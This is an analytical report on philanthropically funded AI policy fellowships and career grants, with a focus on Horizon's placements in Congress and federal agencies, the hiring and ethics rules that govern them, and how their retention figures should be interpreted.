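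Fellows at GovAI spend two weeks exploring the field before settling on a research question with a supervisor. They also attend seminars and meet people who might employ them. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* pays the equivalent of about $91,000 a year, so a young professional can leave a job to take part. GovAI describes the Washington programme as bipartisan and sets no degree requirement, but it looks for applicants with a serious interest in using their careers to help society through the arrival of advanced AI.

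GovAI also offers an "applied track" in London for people who would rather not do traditional research. Partner organisations submit projects, and in summer 2026 these organisations included the UK AI Security Institute, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*. GovAI says Longview and Coefficient have also submitted projects. A fellow can therefore work on a project set by a funder and get to know someone who awards grants.

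The IAPS fellowship focuses on advanced AI and national security. It begins with two weeks in Washington, after which fellows work with a mentor for ten weeks in Washington, in London or remotely. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* offers a research track and an applied track. Past fellows on the applied track have run workshops and helped to assess grant applications. More than half of the previous cohort extended their fellowships by four to 12 weeks.

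Some IAPS fellows are experienced professionals. Yvette Bourcicot had been a senior civilian official in the US Army, and used her fellowship to work on state AI safety laws and ways to verify what AI developers do. For fellows who have already worked in government, the programme mainly adds knowledge of AI.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) does not accept money from for-profit organisations. Its fiscal sponsor is Rethink Priorities, another think tank. Open Philanthropy gave IAPS $2.9 million for salaries and other running costs, including developing researchers, according to Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support*. A general grant like this can help pay for training even if its title doesn't mention a fellowship.

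The Federation of American Scientists wants applicants to its *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* to have a policy idea and a plan for getting someone to adopt it. The fellowship pays about $50 an hour, slightly more than GovAI's hourly rate assuming a 40-hour week. The total is too small to live on, so the fellowship suits people who keep their jobs. The advertisement does not name a funder.

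The federation ran the 2025 fellowship with the Aspen Institute. *Policy Ideas for a Safer AI Future* (Stephenson, Langevin and Gerhardt, 2025) introduces the six policy memos it produced. One called for a national centre to test advanced AI, and another for a way to assess the risks of putting AI into the systems that control nuclear weapons. Fellows learn to build coalitions and approach decision-makers, so the programme openly aims to get policies adopted, whereas CSET describes its role as informing decision-makers.

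MATS does a similar job for technical researchers, in much larger cohorts than the policy programmes. Some people do both. Severin Field, a former Intel engineer, completed MATS before joining IAPS, where he worked on a report about democratic oversight of AI. A second fellowship can help a programmer become a useful policy adviser, but it can also be a stopgap for someone who hasn't found a permanent job.

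Demand for places is high. IAPS chose 29 fellows from more than 5,600 applicants in 2025, or about one in 190 (IAPS, *2025 Year in Review*). The Federation of American Scientists had 3,700 applicants for its latest class (*Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier*, 2026). At the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which runs a research fellowship for lawyers and others, applications rose from 638 to 6,089 in one year (LawAI, *2025 Annual Report*, 2026).

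These figures are evidence against a shortage of people who want to work on AI policy. However, many people must have applied to more than one programme, and AI tools have made it easy to send out a dozen applications. Nobody has published how many of the rejected candidates were good enough. If hundreds were, funding more places would be an obvious use of donors' money, although, as with MATS, people that strong might have entered the field anyway.

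### Grants to change career

A career grant pays an individual to retrain without joining an organised programme. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* covered graduate degrees, unpaid internships and months of private study. Its suggested applicants included someone who wanted to attend law school or take a master's in public policy before working in government. Coefficient preferred people who had thought deeply about global catastrophic risks, and it sometimes turned down good candidates who had found equivalent support elsewhere.

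Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft when she took a BlueDot Impact course on AI safety. A Coefficient grant let her resign and paid for a master's degree in machine learning at University College London. After an internship at Berkeley, she joined the UK AI Security Institute, where she tests advanced models before their release. Another recipient, Bryce Cai, estimated that his move into AI safety would have taken several months longer without his grant, which suggests that even a successful grant may only bring forward a career change that would have happened anyway. Coefficient picked both cases as successes, so they don't show how its grants usually turn out.

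BlueDot began helping to assess these applications in May 2026 and took over the programme on 4 September. By 1 November, Manifund had counted 1,276 BlueDot grants worth $9.15 million, for biosecurity as well as AI safety. Of these, 1,181 were "rapid grants" for things like travel, events and small projects, averaging about $3,000 each. The other 95 were career transition grants, which averaged about $59,000 and made up 62 per cent of the money.

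The new terms in BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* differ from Coefficient's in ways that affect who enters policy work. The grants provide between $20,000 and $200,000 to people who have already taken a concrete step towards the field and can work on the change full-time. Recipients send weekly updates and discuss their progress with BlueDot's staff. If they find a full-time job, they return any remaining money.

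BlueDot generally does not pay for a master's degree or a PhD because it thinks most people have quicker routes. Souly would have needed an exception to get BlueDot funding, as would the future official with a master's in public policy whom Coefficient had in mind. BlueDot may be right about engineers, especially if transformative AI is only a few years away, but government agencies often use degrees to decide whom to interview and how much to pay.

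The change also narrows the programme geographically. Coefficient accepted applicants from any country, whereas BlueDot cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, including China and India. BlueDot is more willing, however, to fund people who could manage without the money. They need only show that it would, for example, let them start sooner or take on something more ambitious.

Horizon's Career Accelerator is aimed more directly at Washington. For nine months, participants get a mentor, online training, help with applications and introductions to hiring managers, usually while working or studying. They can also request up to $100,000 for expenses such as moving to Washington for a job or living costs during an unpaid internship. Horizon judges each request by how much it expects the money to help the person's policy career.

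Covering an unpaid intern's living costs lets people whose parents cannot support them take congressional internships. It also means that a charity funded by AI safety donors is, in effect, paying someone who works for a member of Congress. The accelerator offers this support case by case to people who have found their own positions. Horizon directs anyone who wants a full-time placement of one or two years to its main fellowship.

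## Fellowships that pay staff inside government

A Horizon Fellowship placement takes most of a year to arrange. The application deadline was 30 August 2026 for fellowships starting in the summer of 2027, according to Horizon's call for applications, which Binghamton University reposted.

### From application to placement

Applicants choose one of three tracks: the executive branch, Congress or think tanks. They answer written questions, attend interviews, provide references and take a short paid work test. Horizon looks for expertise in a technology, including expertise gained through private study, but does not ask for policy experience. Past fellows include engineers, historians, lawyers and doctors. Horizon planned to make most of its offers for the 2027 class by the end of November 2026.

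Training runs from January to March. According to a notice at Rutgers University, it lasts ten weeks and is part-time and remote, so fellows can keep their jobs or finish a degree. Fellows learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos and analysing policy. They then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work on technology policy. Ten part-time weeks are enough for the basics, but fellows must learn most of what they learn about policy during the placement.

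In April and May, each fellow looks for a host. Fellows decide which offices to approach, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps them practice for interviews. Hosts decide whether to make an offer, and most fellows choose from more than one. Horizon therefore cannot assign a fellow to an office that does not want one, and it influences placements mainly by choosing whom to admit and whom to introduce.

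Once the placement begins, Horizon pays the fellow, and the host supervises and directs all the work. The first term lasts 12 months, or six for junior fellows, and a second term is possible.

| Level | Typical experience | Yearly salary, 2027 class | Possible hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Less than 3 years, no PhD | $78,000 | Think tanks |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | $130,000 | All three kinds |
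| Senior fellow | 12 years or more, including leadership | $190,000 or more | All three kinds |

Every fellow also receives $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. A mid-level fellow therefore costs Horizon about $150,000 a year, excluding moving costs. The year before, mid-level fellows earned $113,000 and junior fellows $75,000, according to the listing *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, so mid-level salaries have risen by 15 per cent and junior salaries by 4 per cent.

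The senior level is new, and Horizon expects senior fellows to lead projects and advise senior decision-makers. A salary of $190,000 is hard to reconcile with Zwetsloot's earlier aim of keeping pay modest. Horizon seems to have decided to make an exception for very experienced people.

The classes have grown from 15 fellows in the first, which Open Philanthropy ran, to 35 in 2026. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), a job advertisement from January, reports more than 80 fellows in full-time placements since 2022, before the 2026 class. It lists a shortage of Horizon staff as the main obstacle to further growth. Money is probably less of an obstacle, because if all 35 fellows earned $113,000 for a full year, their salaries would total about $4 million, a fifth of Horizon's net assets at the end of 2024.

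It is harder to say how many fellows work in government. Only five of the first 15 did, and the others went to think tanks. In October 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported more than a dozen fellows with Open Philanthropy funding across the same three kinds of host, without a breakdown. Horizon's recent recruitment notices list prominent hosts, such as the Commerce and State Departments, the defence research agency DARPA and the Senate Commerce Committee, but not how many fellows each took. Those lists are meant to attract applicants, so they are a poor guide to the share of fellows who work in government. An outsider could make a proper count from the profiles of fellows that Horizon publishes.

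### How an agency can take an outside-paid fellow

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) lets nonprofits send people to federal agencies, but it does not appear to cover placements in the offices of members of Congress or in congressional committees. Press accounts often use the Act to explain both kinds of placement. Fortune (2023) wrote that it lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows on Capitol Hill or in the federal government, and the Washington Examiner has made the same claim.

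The Act allows assignments to a "Federal agency". The statutory definition covers executive agencies, military departments and the courts. It also covers several bodies that serve Congress, including the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the Botanic Garden. It does not list the House, the Senate, their members' offices or their committees.

The federal regulations may offer a way around this. *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, in the eCFR, lets the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency, extend the Act to "similar agencies" of the legislative branch. But a senator's office has little in common with agencies already covered, such as the Botanic Garden. Both chambers also have separate rules for fellows, so Congress has no obvious need for the Act.

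For an executive agency, the Act works like the loan of an employee. The employee, the agency and the outside employer sign a written agreement before the assignment starts. The assignment can last up to two years, and they can extend it by up to two more. The agency or the outside employer can end it at any time, with 30 days' notice where possible, and it ends automatically if the person stops working for the outside employer. The regulations let the charity that employs the person recall them, but give a donor no such power.

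Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor, is a straightforward example. He worked on AI in the Biden White House while on leave from the university, which remained his employer. In the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, he said that both President Biden and President Trump had used the Act to hire AI experts.

Horizon would find the Act harder to use than Georgetown did, because universities qualify automatically but a nonprofit like Horizon has to show that one of its principal functions is to provide services such as advice, research or education to "governments or universities concerned with public management". The agency that wants the employee decides whether the nonprofit qualifies after checking its founding documents and tax status. Horizon has a reasonable case, since it trains people to work in government.

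A bigger difficulty is that the person must already have worked for the outside employer in a career position for at least 90 days. Horizon starts paying a fellow's full-time salary when the placement begins, so a new fellow would not yet meet that condition. Horizon could put some fellows on its payroll earlier, or a university could employ them instead. Even then, an agency might doubt that a 12-month fellowship counts as a career position.

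Agencies can also use Schedule A(r), which lets them appoint people through fellowship programmes without the usual competition for a civil service job. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flexible Hiring Resources for Federal Managers* (2023) covers both routes and uses the fellowship of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) as its example of Schedule A(r). Horizon's calls for applications mention neither route, so it is unclear which one its fellows use or whether this varies by agency. For any fellow on an IPA assignment, the agency has to keep a copy of the written agreement, which would confirm the route.

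### What the House and Senate allow

House Rule 24 forbids members from using private money to support their official work. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) explains that the ban covers free labour, because a donated employee is as useful to an office as the money to hire one. The manual makes an exception for fellowships that mainly benefit the fellow's education and give no undue advantage to special interests.

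The manual defines a fellow as someone on an established mid-career education programme whose usual employer keeps paying them. A company scientist on a year's leave fits that definition better than a Horizon fellow who has resigned from a job. But the manual also lets offices accept people whom an outside sponsor pays to take part in an educational programme. In an example close to Horizon's arrangement, a foreign visitor spends six months in a member's office while an educational programme in Washington provides a stipend and health insurance.

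The sponsor must be independent of the office and willing to confirm its sponsorship in writing. Members may choose their fellows, but they and their staff may not raise money for a programme that places fellows with them. An office that wants an AI adviser can therefore take a Horizon fellow but cannot ask a donor to pay for one. The office should not give fellows work that benefits the sponsor, except by adding to the fellow's own knowledge. Fellows may not carry House business cards.

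The House committee has enforced the underlying rule in cases involving informal helpers. In the late 1990s an investigative subcommittee examined Speaker Newt Gingrich's use of an adviser on urban issues who was paid by an outside organisation and often attended official meetings. It warned members to limit their use of outside resources but did not bring a charge. In the next Congress, another member admitted a violation involving his former chief of staff, who had managed his schedule for 18 months after resigning. These cases show that the committee objects when someone off the payroll does an employee's regular work for a long time, but neither helper was on an educational programme, so it is unclear how the committee would treat a Horizon fellow.

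Offices have a reason to want fellows even if they could afford another employee. A House committee that has filled all its posts can still accept a fellow, because the Committee on House Administration's *Committees' Congressional Handbook* counts fellows as staff but not as employees, and only employees count towards the limit on a committee's size.

In the Senate, the supervising senator decides whether a fellowship is mainly educational, according to guidance from the Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021). Rule 41, in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, requires a fellow who works full-time for more than 90 days in a year to agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. It also requires the supervisor of a fellow who stays for more than four weeks to report who pays the fellow and how much. The supervisor files that report when the fellow starts,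 at the end of each quarter and when the fellow leaves.

POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct, found that the House kept no records on fellows and required no disclosure about them, and it called for stronger safeguards. If that is still the case, an outsider can check who pays a Senate fellow but has to rely on the office or the sponsor to learn who pays a House fellow.

In both chambers, the educational test is difficult to apply to technology fellows. An engineer who helps to draft a bill on AI learns a great deal, but also does work that the office would otherwise pay for or leave undone. The rules depend on which benefit is greater, and in the Senate, the senator who receives the free help makes that judgment. A strict reading would rule out many useful fellowships, so offices understandably tend to interpret the rules generously.

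The rules do not specify how a congressional fellowship ends early. Presumably the office can stop accepting the fellow's help and Horizon can stop paying, but Horizon's call does not describe a procedure for either.

### The AI Rapid Response Fellowship

In July 2026 Horizon advertised a second programme, for agencies that needed help with AI security sooner (Ogar, 2026, *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*). Applications closed on 22 July, and Horizon planned to assess candidates over the following weeks and start placing them in executive branch offices as soon as possible. It wanted people who could be useful from their first day, with experience in areas such as cybersecurity, machine learning, biosecurity or China.

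Candidates with roughly two to six years of experience can earn $170,000 to $200,000 or more. Those with 10 to 15 years or more start at $250,000. The lower range is $40,000 to $70,000 above an ordinary Horizon fellow's salary. That makes sense if Horizon is competing with technology companies for people who already have good jobs. Applicants must be US citizens, whereas the main fellowship accepts anyone eligible to work in the United States. Most posts are in Washington, but a few may be remote or in cities such as San Francisco.

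This programme would fit poorly in Congress. Fellows in House offices must be there mainly to learn, which would be hard to claim of someone who is there to contribute from the first day. Executive agencies do not have this requirement.

The IPA's 90-day condition could delay placements, however. If Horizon first employed a fellow in mid-August, it could not send them to an agency under the IPA until mid-November. A candidate who already worked for a university could start sooner, with the university as the formal employer. A Schedule A(r) appointment might also avoid the delay.

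Horizon does not appear to have announced any placements from the programme by early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that none had begun, because an office working on AI security may not want to publicise its new staff. But speed is the main reason for a separate programme, and outsiders cannot tell whether the new programme was faster than the old one until Horizon says when the first fellows started work.

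### Horizon and other fellowships

The Congressional Research Service's *Internships in Congressional Offices* (2022) notes that an employer, professional association or other sponsor often pays congressional fellows, and that offices do not usually create fellowships themselves. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists many such programmes, on subjects from child development to national security. In one of them, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a private foundation with a strong interest in health policy, sponsors mid-career health specialists, which makes the programme a close precedent for Horizon.

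The AAAS fellowships, which began in 1973, are the best-known model for scientists. Fellows choose a year-long assignment in a congressional office or a federal agency, according to Caltech's *Public Policy & Public Service Fellowships*. About 30 partner societies take part, each with its own application procedure, degree requirements and stipend, according to Hobnob Blog's *Fellowships and Internships in Washington, DC*. The decisions are therefore spread among many professions.

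AAAS has also accepted money from the industry that its fellows may help to regulate. In 2023 it ran a "rapid response cohort" of AI fellows in Congress with substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. This cohort was unrelated to Horizon's later programme. According to fundsforNGOs, Horizon says it accepts no corporate or government money and depends on foundations and individual donors.

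TechCongress places technologists only in Congress. It brought 16 fellows to Washington in January 2026 for three weeks of orientation, and its later *Where They're Serving* lists placements for a class of 15. Fellows interview with offices after the orientation, according to its *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections*, so they move to the city before they know where they will work. Horizon's fellows can stay in their old jobs until they have an offer, which is safer for someone with a family or a mortgage, but TechCongress fellows can meet congressional staff in person throughout their search.

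| | Horizon | TechCongress | AAAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known sources of money | Foundations and individuals | Includes grants from Horizon | Partner societies; companies for one AI group |
| Hosts | Congress, agencies, think tanks | Congress | Congress, agencies |
| Preparation | Ten weeks, part-time and remote | Three weeks in Washington | not given |
| Length of placement | Up to two years | 10 to 12 months | One year |
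| 2026 class | 35 | 15 placed | not given |

The length given for the TechCongress fellowship comes from *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, a 2023 comparison on the Effective Altruism Forum. Horizon has made fellowship grants to TechCongress, and fellows from both programmes attended a launch event on Capitol Hill in January 2026, according to TechCongress.

Both parties use these programmes. TechCongress has placed fellows with Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, according to its *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*, and under Nancy Pelosi when she was the Democratic Speaker, according to a copy of its home page at Longterm Wiki. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it does not screen applicants for ideological alignment. Horizon's past hosts include the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation and the more centrist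 Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Showing that either programme is balanced between the parties would require a count of its fellows by party.

The Foundation for American Innovation runs a fellowship specifically for conservatives. A Republican office can assume that a fellow from that programme broadly shares its outlook, whereas it has to find out in the interview whether a Horizon fellow does. This probably makes trust easier to establish, but it may also leave the fellow with fewer places to go when control of a committee or the White House changes. People can move between conservative and nonpartisan organisations. Lars Schönander, for example, worked for the foundation before he joined TechCongress, which placed him with the majority staff of the Senate Small Business Committee.

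Unlike the older programmes, Horizon hopes its fellows will stay in government or policy afterwards, and many of them are changing careers. The typical fellow described in the House manual has an employer to return to. A fellow who wants a permanent job has a stronger reason to please the host, and a weaker tie to any previous employer, than someone on a year's leave.

Horizon is also unusual because its largest known donor, Good Ventures, has funded think tanks that can host its fellows and much of the AI policy research that a fellow in Congress might read. A society of geophysicists, by contrast, might just send one scientist to the Senate each year. Good Ventures' funding does not give it control over what a fellow writes, since the office directs the work. But an office that takes a fellow to hear a new perspective may hear ideas it has already read in reports from Good Ventures' other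 grantees.

### Where a placement can fail

Nearly all of Horizon's fellows find a host. The January 2026 advertisement gave a placement rate of 100 per cent, and the call for the 2027 class gives "nearly 100%", so at least one fellow may have gone unmatched in between. The rate does not show how many fellows got the kind of post they wanted, since someone who hoped for a Senate committee and ended up at a think tank would still count as placed. It also excludes applicants whom Horizon rejected because they would have been hard to place.

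Security clearances are a more common obstacle in national security posts. Several potential hosts for the Rapid Response programme require one, and Ogar reports that applicants who have held a clearance before can start much sooner. For the main fellowship, an offer in May leaves only a few months for a background investigation before a summer start. Horizon begins paying a full-time salary when the placement starts, so a fellow who resigns from their current job too early could have no income if the clearance is delayed, unless Horizon makes an exception.

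A hiring freeze would affect the two agency routes differently. President Trump froze most federal civilian hiring in January 2025. An appointment under Schedule A(r) is a form of hiring, so a freeze could block it. A freeze is less likely to block an IPA assignment, at least in principle, because the person can remain on the outside employer's payroll. Agencies may still hesitate to take on fellows while cutting their own staff, because fellows need supervision.

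A congressional fellow who starts in the summer of 2027 and takes a second term would still be serving in November 2028, when every House seat and about a third of the Senate's are up for election. If the member hosting the fellow loses, the fellow may have to find another office for the remaining months. The 2027 class avoids the upheaval after the 2026 midterms because matching will not begin until April, three months after the new Congress convenes.

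Other placements go ahead but achieve little because the fellow is too inexperienced to be useful to the office. Horizon reduces this risk by placing junior fellows only in think tanks, where a supervisor can correct a draft before anyone in government relies on it. But a busy legislative director may still assign constituents' letters to a software engineer with four years of experience and ten weeks of policy training. An office that doesn't pay for a fellow also loses little by giving them unimportant work. Horizon can advise fellows to ask about their duties before they accept an offer, but it has no authority to change the work once they start.

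## From fellowship to permanent post in agencies and AI institutes

When a fellowship ends, so does the outside salary, and the fellow has no claim to a job in the host office. Horizon gives career advice and makes introductions, but the fellow still needs a job offer. A congressional office can hire a fellow almost immediately, while a federal agency may need months, even if everyone there wants the fellow to stay.

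### Routes into a permanent post

The simplest route is an offer from the host, and Congress has the most freedom to hire this way. A member or committee chair can hire someone without advertising the job if the office has the money and is below its staff limit. By the end of the fellowship, the office has seen a year of the fellow's work. The Washington Examiner, drawing on profiles that Horizon published, reported that a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the data scientist at the Bureau of Industry and Security both received offers to continue in government. It did not specify whether their hosts made the offers or whether the posts were permanent.

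Agencies fill most permanent posts competitively. They advertise the job, assess the applicants and give preference to veterans, so a fellow has to compete with other applicants. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025), a study of public service fellowships, cites an average of 98 days for federal hiring, more than twice as long as in the private sector. At that pace, a fellow whose term ends on 31 August would need a suitable vacancy by late May to avoid a gap in pay. These posts are also generally open only to US citizens, so Horizon fellows who are not citizens usually cannot take this route.

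Direct-hire authority shortens the hiring process for jobs with a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need. The Bureau of Industry and Security has used it to advertise for a general engineer, who would study which goods and technical data might transfer sensitive technology abroad. The bureau did not have to rate and rank the applicants or give veterans preference. A manager could more easily hire a good candidate they already knew this way, but the candidate would still have to qualify as an engineer, and many data scientists do not.

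IPA assignments and Schedule A(r) appointments are temporary. By contrast, the Presidential Management Fellows programme, the government's own scheme for people with graduate degrees, let agencies move fellows into permanent posts without another competition. The Trump administration closed it in 2025.

A political appointment requires the administration's approval but no competitive hiring process, and it usually ends when the administration does. Experience from an earlier term helps. The Trump administration chose Chris Fall to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the US government. Fall was an Energy Department official in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. A former fellow is more likely to get a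 junior post advising someone like Fall, and contacts in the president's party would help. The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, so some alumni should have such contacts whichever party wins.

Other fellows reach government through a think tank. Horizon's director told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows can spend one year at a think tank and the next in Congress or an agency, or the reverse. Brian O'Neil, who has a master's degree in biological threats, planned to start at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, in June 2025 and then move to the executive branch, according to Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O’Neil (’25) Enters the Policy World*. Starting at a think tank gives newcomers time to learn the subject and meet officials before they work in government.

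But a think tank can also keep a fellow on. Hadrien Pouget, a computer scientist in Open Philanthropy's first class, went to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace as a junior fellow. He later became an associate fellow there and worked on the EU's AI Act and technical standards, but has since left, according to Carnegie's page *Hadrien Pouget*.

### Careers in five institutions

Lisa Einstein is the clearest example of a donor-funded fellow rising inside a host agency. Open Philanthropy listed her in its first class of fellows, in 2022, with a placement at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect government networks and critical infrastructure. According to CISA, she became executive director of its cybersecurity advisory committee that year and its senior adviser for AI in 2023. The agency made her its first chief AI officer in August 2024.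 She resigned in February 2025, according to Nextgov's *CISA's chief AI officer resigned last month* (2025).

Open Philanthropy supported the placement, so the funding link is direct, but Einstein may not have needed the fellowship to reach CISA. She had studied computer science and international policy at Stanford and had led a research team for H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser. She might have found another way in, perhaps a year or two later. It is also unclear from the dates which hiring route CISA used after the fellowship.

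Emily Weinstein's post at the Bureau of Industry and Security was temporary. She studied Chinese science and technology at CSET before becoming its "Commerce Department Fellow". CSET's *Emily S. Weinstein* lists her as a senior adviser, on an IPA assignment, in the office of the under secretary who runs the bureau. Open Philanthropy was CSET's main founding donor, so its money may have helped to pay her. But CSET had other donors, and under the IPA the agency can cover some or all of the salary. While at CSET, Weinstein had written about export controls and testified before a congressional commission on China. If Open Philanthropy's money made a difference, it may have done so earlier, by funding the research that made her useful to the bureau.

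CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists ordinary federal hiring, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits as ways to get involved. The centre wants software engineers, AI researchers, biologists and specialists in cybersecurity and measurement. It has offices in San Francisco and Washington.

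Jason Liang is one of CAISI's technical staff and tests AI systems for national security risks. He was previously a product manager at Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, and then a technology policy fellow in the House of Representatives, according to *Jason Liang*, a profile from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Several of the best-known technology fellowships in Congress have AI safety donors, but the profile names neither the House programme nor its sponsor, so it doesn't establish a link between his fellowship and such a donor. CAISI might also well have hired someone from Scale AI who had never worked in the House.

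Joseph Bloom reached the UK AI Security Institute without a placement fellowship. He had been an independent researcher for six months when Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch, two Manifund regrantors, gave him $25,000 in July 2023. The grant paid for another six months of research, according to Manifund. Bloom used it to release SAE Lens, a software library for studying what happens inside AI models, and to work with Google DeepMind on a related project. He now leads the institute's work on model transparency.

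Manifund can document the payment, the research and the later job. The research is closely related to the job, so the grant plausibly helped. But Bloom had already supported himself for six months, and another funder might have paid for the work. The regrantors could not have been aiming for this post, because the British government did not set up the institute until that November. The institute gained a specialist because someone had paid for useful research, much as it gained Alexandra Souly after a Coefficient grant paid for her master's degree.

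Philanthropic funding is harder to link to individual officials at the EU AI Office, which enforces parts of the AI Act. Talos Network runs a fellowship for people who want to work in European AI policy. Fellows take an eight-week course, spend a week meeting policymakers in Brussels and can then work for four to six months at a think tank or similar organisation. In a funding proposal on Manifund, Talos reported that many alumni had roles at the AI Office. It strongly prefers EU citizens because they are eligible for key posts. The proposal does not show who paid for the training of any official now at the office, and fellows usually start at another organisation, so they still have to win the Commission job themselves.

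Alex Moltzau, who works on AI regulation at the AI Office, took a different route. Norway's digitalisation ministry seconded him there as a national expert, and he joined on the day the office opened, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Policy Fellowship for Alex Moltzau*. A seconded expert stays on the home employer's payroll, much like an IPA assignee. Moltzau is also a fellow of the Cambridge centre, but he was already at the AI Office when the centre announced the fellowship. Anyone counting officials with "fellow" on their CVs would need to check whether the fellowship came before the post.

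### What the retention figures count

These careers are known because an employer or a funder chose to publish them. A retention rate should also include alumni whose careers were not published, but Horizon's rate has appeared in several versions.

| Date | Share who stayed | What counts as staying |
|---|---|---|
| Undated, from Founders Pledge | 100% | Policy and public service roles |
| July 2025 | 100% | Full-time policy and public service posts, or graduate programmes |
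| July 2025 | More than 90% | Full-time roles in policy and government |
| January 2026 | "A large majority" | Policy and public service careers |
| July 2026 | Over 90% | Full-time roles in policy and government |

Founders Pledge gave its figure when Horizon had placed more than 50 fellows, but the figure covers only those who had finished. The two figures for July 2025 come from the same notice, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, and are compatible if up to a tenth of alumni had gone to graduate school. The vaguer wording of January 2026 comes from a job advertisement by the Horizon Institute for Public Service. It may refer to whole careers, or the writer may not have looked up the number. It is weak evidence that the share fell, especially since "over 90%" appeared again six months later.

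Horizon does not give the number of alumni or the date it checked their jobs. The July 2026 notice that Binghamton University reposted mentions a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni, but that figure includes people still on fellowships. If 60 people had finished, for example, "over 90 per cent" would mean that at least 55 had gone into policy or government. The notice describes moves made after the fellowship ended, so someone who took a government job and resigned six months later could still count.

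The rate also combines government with think tanks, so Pouget's job at Carnegie would count as much as Einstein's at CISA. This is reasonable for a programme that places people in both, but a donor who wants more technical expertise inside government needs to see the government share separately. The employers that Horizon names include the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a temporary advisory body that Congress created. A full-time post there is public service but not a permanent civil service job.

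The word "transitioned" overstates the career change that some fellows made. According to Open Philanthropy's published biographies, at least five of the 15 people in the first class had already worked in a federal agency or as a contractor for one. For example, Jess Rogers had worked on arms control at the State Department, and Joseph Keller had been an AAAS fellow at the National Science Foundation. A fellowship may have moved them to a more important subject or a better office, but the fact that they stayed in policy is weak evidence that it brought them into the field.

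Talos Network publishes a clearer figure, reporting that 58 of its 83 alumni (70 per cent) moved into roles that contribute directly to advanced AI policy and safety between 2022 and 2025. That is lower than Horizon's rate, but Talos's definition is narrower and would exclude, for example, a Horizon alumnus working on biotechnology policy unrelated to AI. Talos alumni also had shorter placements than Horizon's, or none. MATS's figure of more than 80 per cent includes jobs at AI companies. Because of these differences, the three rates cannot be used to rank the programmes.

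GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* lists places where its alumni, affiliates and staff have worked, including the White House, the EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute, but does not show how many of them went into government. TechCongress names the office where each past fellow started, so outsiders can follow individual careers. It placed Zeena Nisar with the House Foreign Affairs Committee in 2022, and she later became a policy adviser at the biotechnology commission, according to Georgetown University's *Zeena Nisar*. To calculate a retention rate, someone would have to trace every past fellow's career in this way.

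People also leave government for industry after years in the field. *Alumni outcomes*, from the Cambridge research fellowship ERA, describes a graduate who pursued opportunities with the UN and the US government, became a research scholar at GovAI and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. Whether that counts as staying depends on whether the donor meant to fund public servants or people working on the problem anywhere.

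### The federal job cuts of 2025

The cuts severely tested any programme that promises careers in government. Partnership for Public Service's *2025 in review* (2026) describes mass layoffs and the "wholesale decimation of federal agencies". New civil servants were especially exposed because agencies can dismiss them more easily during the probationary period they normally serve. A fellow who had just won a permanent post could therefore be less secure than one whose salary Horizon still paid.

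Horizon's headline rate was above 90 per cent both in July 2025 and a year later. Its alumni may have escaped the worst of the cuts, or some may have moved from agencies to think tanks, which would leave the rate unchanged. One small sign of a shift is that Horizon's 2025 notice listed CISA as both a past host and an employer of alumni, while the 2026 notice mentions it in neither role. The notices give only examples, so the omission could be chance.

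Elizabeth Linos, who led the fellowship study, warned in an interview with Harvard Kennedy School that closing the Presidential Management Fellows programme would send talented people to other sectors and make government look like an unreliable employer. With fewer official routes into government, Horizon's privately funded fellowship could become more valuable to those who get in, but they could also find it harder to stay afterwards.

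### How many people a fellowship adds

A high retention rate does not show how many alumni would have entered policy without the fellowship. Linos and colleagues tried to estimate this for four other programmes: Foster America, Govern For America, the Public Rights Project and the Presidential Management Fellows. They compared fellows with finalists who did not get an offer or a placement. Using public professional profiles, they followed the careers of 2,141 people for up to 19 years, including the ten years before each person applied.

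The researchers compared the change in government employment among fellows after the fellowship began with the change among finalists. This removes any constant advantage that fellows already had. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to work in government. The gap narrowed over time but was still significant eight years after the programme started.

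The fellowships had a large effect, but 57 per cent of the finalists in the comparison group worked in government at some point after the fellowship period without having had one. Other finalists were more likely than fellows to go into universities, professional services or private companies.

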